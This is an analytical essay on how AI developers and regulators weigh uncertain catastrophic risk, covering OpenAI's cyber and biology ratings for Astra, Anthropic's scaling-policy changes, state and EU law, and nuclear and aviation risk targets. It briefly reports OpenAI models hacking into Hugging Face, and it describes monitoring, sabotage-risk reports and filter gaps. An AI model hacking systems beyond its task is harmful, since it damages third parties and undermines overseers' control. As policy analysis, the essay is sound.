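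OpenAI added extra safeguards because of the rating. It trained the models to withhold dangerous details, monitored conversations automatically and acted against accounts that appeared to misuse the product.

"No definitive evidence" is even vaguer than "could not rule out". A company could write it whether it was 5% or 90% sure that its model had crossed the line. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a security organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, nonetheless praised the early classification as a practice for other developers to copy. It also raised the question of how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user, which matters at least as much as the classification.

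In hindsight, the caution may have been unnecessary. The Active Site trial, which ran that summer, found no clear benefit for novices, though it could easily have missed a modest one. WDBO reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said Opus 4 and another 2025 model had been "well below the threshold" for helping sophisticated users with dangerous biology. But the ASL-3 threshold concerned people with only basic training, so this statement does not settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

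OpenAI still applied the same bar to biology in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". Astra exceeded the company's marks on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On a virology test, for example, it scored about 56%, against 31% for a strong human expert.

One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI handled refusals. On a 60-question test of practical know-how, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% mark. It had declined to answer many questions fully, and OpenAI could not tell from the refusals how many of them it could have answered. OpenAI assumed the most dangerous possibility and counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions.

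OpenAI was less cautious about the next level, "Critical", which covers a model that helps experts develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or that does all the work itself. Astra did not reach Critical on any of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for it, and OpenAI treated this as enough to keep the High safeguards. It added that further laboratory trials might change its view of the High rating too.

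### The cost of caution about Astra

Filters on biology questions inconvenience a small number of users. Caution about Astra's hacking abilities cost OpenAI much more.

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a broad goal.

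OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted through software tools. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run.

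OpenAI was responding partly to the suspicion about Astra and partly to harm that had already happened, since the two-week pause followed the July incident in which other OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face. The restrictions on Astra, however, began while its abilities were still in doubt.

The doubt lasted less than a month. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws in one test and taken over a computer through a web browser in another. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September with limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The delay was costly but temporary, and OpenAI used it to gather better evidence and build safeguards.

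In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI released a Critical model nine months later because the company itself judged that the safeguards the label had triggered "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic will maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections against known weapons for models that can significantly help people who have basic training. The original doubt about whether its models can give such help has also shrunk. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as having probably crossed the threshold for help with known weapons.

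The bigger change concerns expensive measures. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and gave several reasons. One was that ASL-3 had been affordable, but a company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. For example, RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

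Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive. Anthropic called this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". It kept taking precautions itself, but accepted that its doubts gave other companies and governments little reason to join in.

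The revised policy contains a firm promise to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could fully replace the company's researchers or lead to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
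- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good.

These promises require evidence about competitors, so even overwhelming evidence that a model was dangerous would not trigger them if a careless rival was close behind. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones might set the pace. In terms of the break-even formula, it doubts that a delay by one company would reduce the danger much, and fears that it could increase it. The argument is coherent but also convenient, because a company in a close race can nearly always point to a rival. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, which leaves the decision to its discretion.

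In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but found it "increasingly difficult" to be confident. Its response to such doubt was less demanding than a pause: it had promised to write a report on the danger of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### How likely the harm must be under the law

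Lawmakers have mostly avoided naming a probability. California's SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks but attaches no number to either word. A one-in-a-billion danger would presumably not be material, but a company and a court could easily disagree about a one-in-10,000 danger.

Many of the law's duties apply regardless of how dangerous a model is. The lighter ones apply to every developer of a frontier model, and the heavier ones only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

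Under SB 53, likelihood matters more after something has gone wrong. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to block a model's release.

The law therefore holds companies to their own standards of caution without setting how strict those standards must be. The standards companies publish to comply with the law may also be narrower than their voluntary ones. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes that draws only on the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework.

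New York's legislature first chose a stronger rule. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, probably by weighing the danger against the benefits and the cost of safeguards. The amended act instead follows California's approach of requiring publication and reporting.

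The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more. Companies can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm from the most capable models, in words or numbers. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets the criteria. As in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company has to show that the risk is low enough.

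The AI Act also gives the European Commission powers that California lacks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could meet that standard without proving that a disaster was likely or imminent.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the leaked draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised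 to rewrite it.

| Rule | Standard of likelihood | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" risk | Company publishes and follows its own framework |
| RAISE Act as first passed | "Unreasonable risk" | Company may not release the model |
| EU code of practice | Above the company's own limit for acceptable risk | Company does not go ahead |
| EU AI Act | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Commission can require the company to reduce the risk |
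| Leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | Government can block the model |

The government could not have used the leaked bill's standard against Opus 4 in May 2025, because even Anthropic did not know whether the model had crossed its threshold. It makes some sense to ask more of a government than of a company, since a company that restricts its own product can change its mind the next day, while a government that blocks a product overrides someone else's decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put the burden of proof on the government.

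But "imminent" is a poor test for some of these dangers. A person who used a model to plan a biological attack might need a year to carry it out, so the danger could be serious long before it was imminent. If a company had released the model's weights for anyone to download, a later court order would achieve very little.

### Industries that use numbers

Regulators of older industries are much more specific. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* include a target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or later. The chance of such an accident at a site should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the ideal is 1 in 10 million. Between the two figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

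For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* is that a system failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a simple calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of these. The engineers who set the standard assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided the risk among them:

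(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The engineers had accident records, but the figure of 100 failures was an arbitrary assumption. They worked backwards from a level of danger that passengers already accepted.

A regulator could do the same for AI, at least for the first step. The experts in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that AI with top virology skills would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is 1,200 times the British limit for a nuclear site. If ten AI companies shared the increase equally, each company's share would be 120 times the limit, for an event that kills at least a thousand times as many people. Even if the experts overestimated the increase a hundredfold, each company would still be slightly above the limit.

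The second step, showing that a model meets the limit, is much harder. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing it thousands of times, but nobody can do the same for a malicious person who looks for a way around a filter and tries again when the filter improves. The comparison is a reason to ask AI companies what level of risk they consider acceptable, but a precise claim to have met that level would deserve little trust.

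Aviation also shows that a strict limit can fail when the analysis behind it is wrong. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment of the 737 MAX that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in a new flight control system. Crews could not do so on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

### Cheap measures and costly ones

In these cases, unresolved doubt has usually been enough to justify filters, monitoring and reports, which companies can afford and later remove, while longer delays and outright bans have required more, such as a court finding or evidence about competitors. The restrictions on Astra are a partial exception, because OpenAI accepted substantial costs while its tests were still inconclusive. But it expected to know more soon, and the Hugging Face incident had already shown that its models could do damage.

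There are only a few cases, though, and the companies described their own decisions. A company that ignored a worrying test result would have little reason to publish that, so the record probably makes the industry look more careful than it is.

Inexpensive measures can also have large gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters introduced with Opus 4 did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, so they were probably less dangerous than the same number of anonymous users, but a large system that Anthropic controlled lacked the safeguard for eleven months.

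Some critics think companies can change their own safety standards too easily. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may be right, but a standard is a weak constraint if the company can change it a week before first applying it.

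*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the April 2025 framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its rules generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is less critical. It says that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. SB 53 only slightly limits such weakening. A large developer that makes a material change to its published framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker.

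Other critics think the companies exaggerate the danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing sceptic about AI catastrophe, made a similar accusation the following month and warned that regulation driven by such fears could eliminate freely available models.

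An accusation about motives is not evidence about whether a model helps people make weapons. These critics have a stronger argument when they say the evidence is weak, because the companies themselves admitted that they had no proof, and the best laboratory trial found no clear effect. Strict safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocks questions about toxins could slow the search for similar drugs. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, only weeks before defenders faced the attacks of autumn 2026.

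Both groups of critics have trouble making their case because "cannot rule out" has no number attached. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the phrase means a 1% chance or a 40% chance, or whether it meant the same thing for Astra as for Opus 4.
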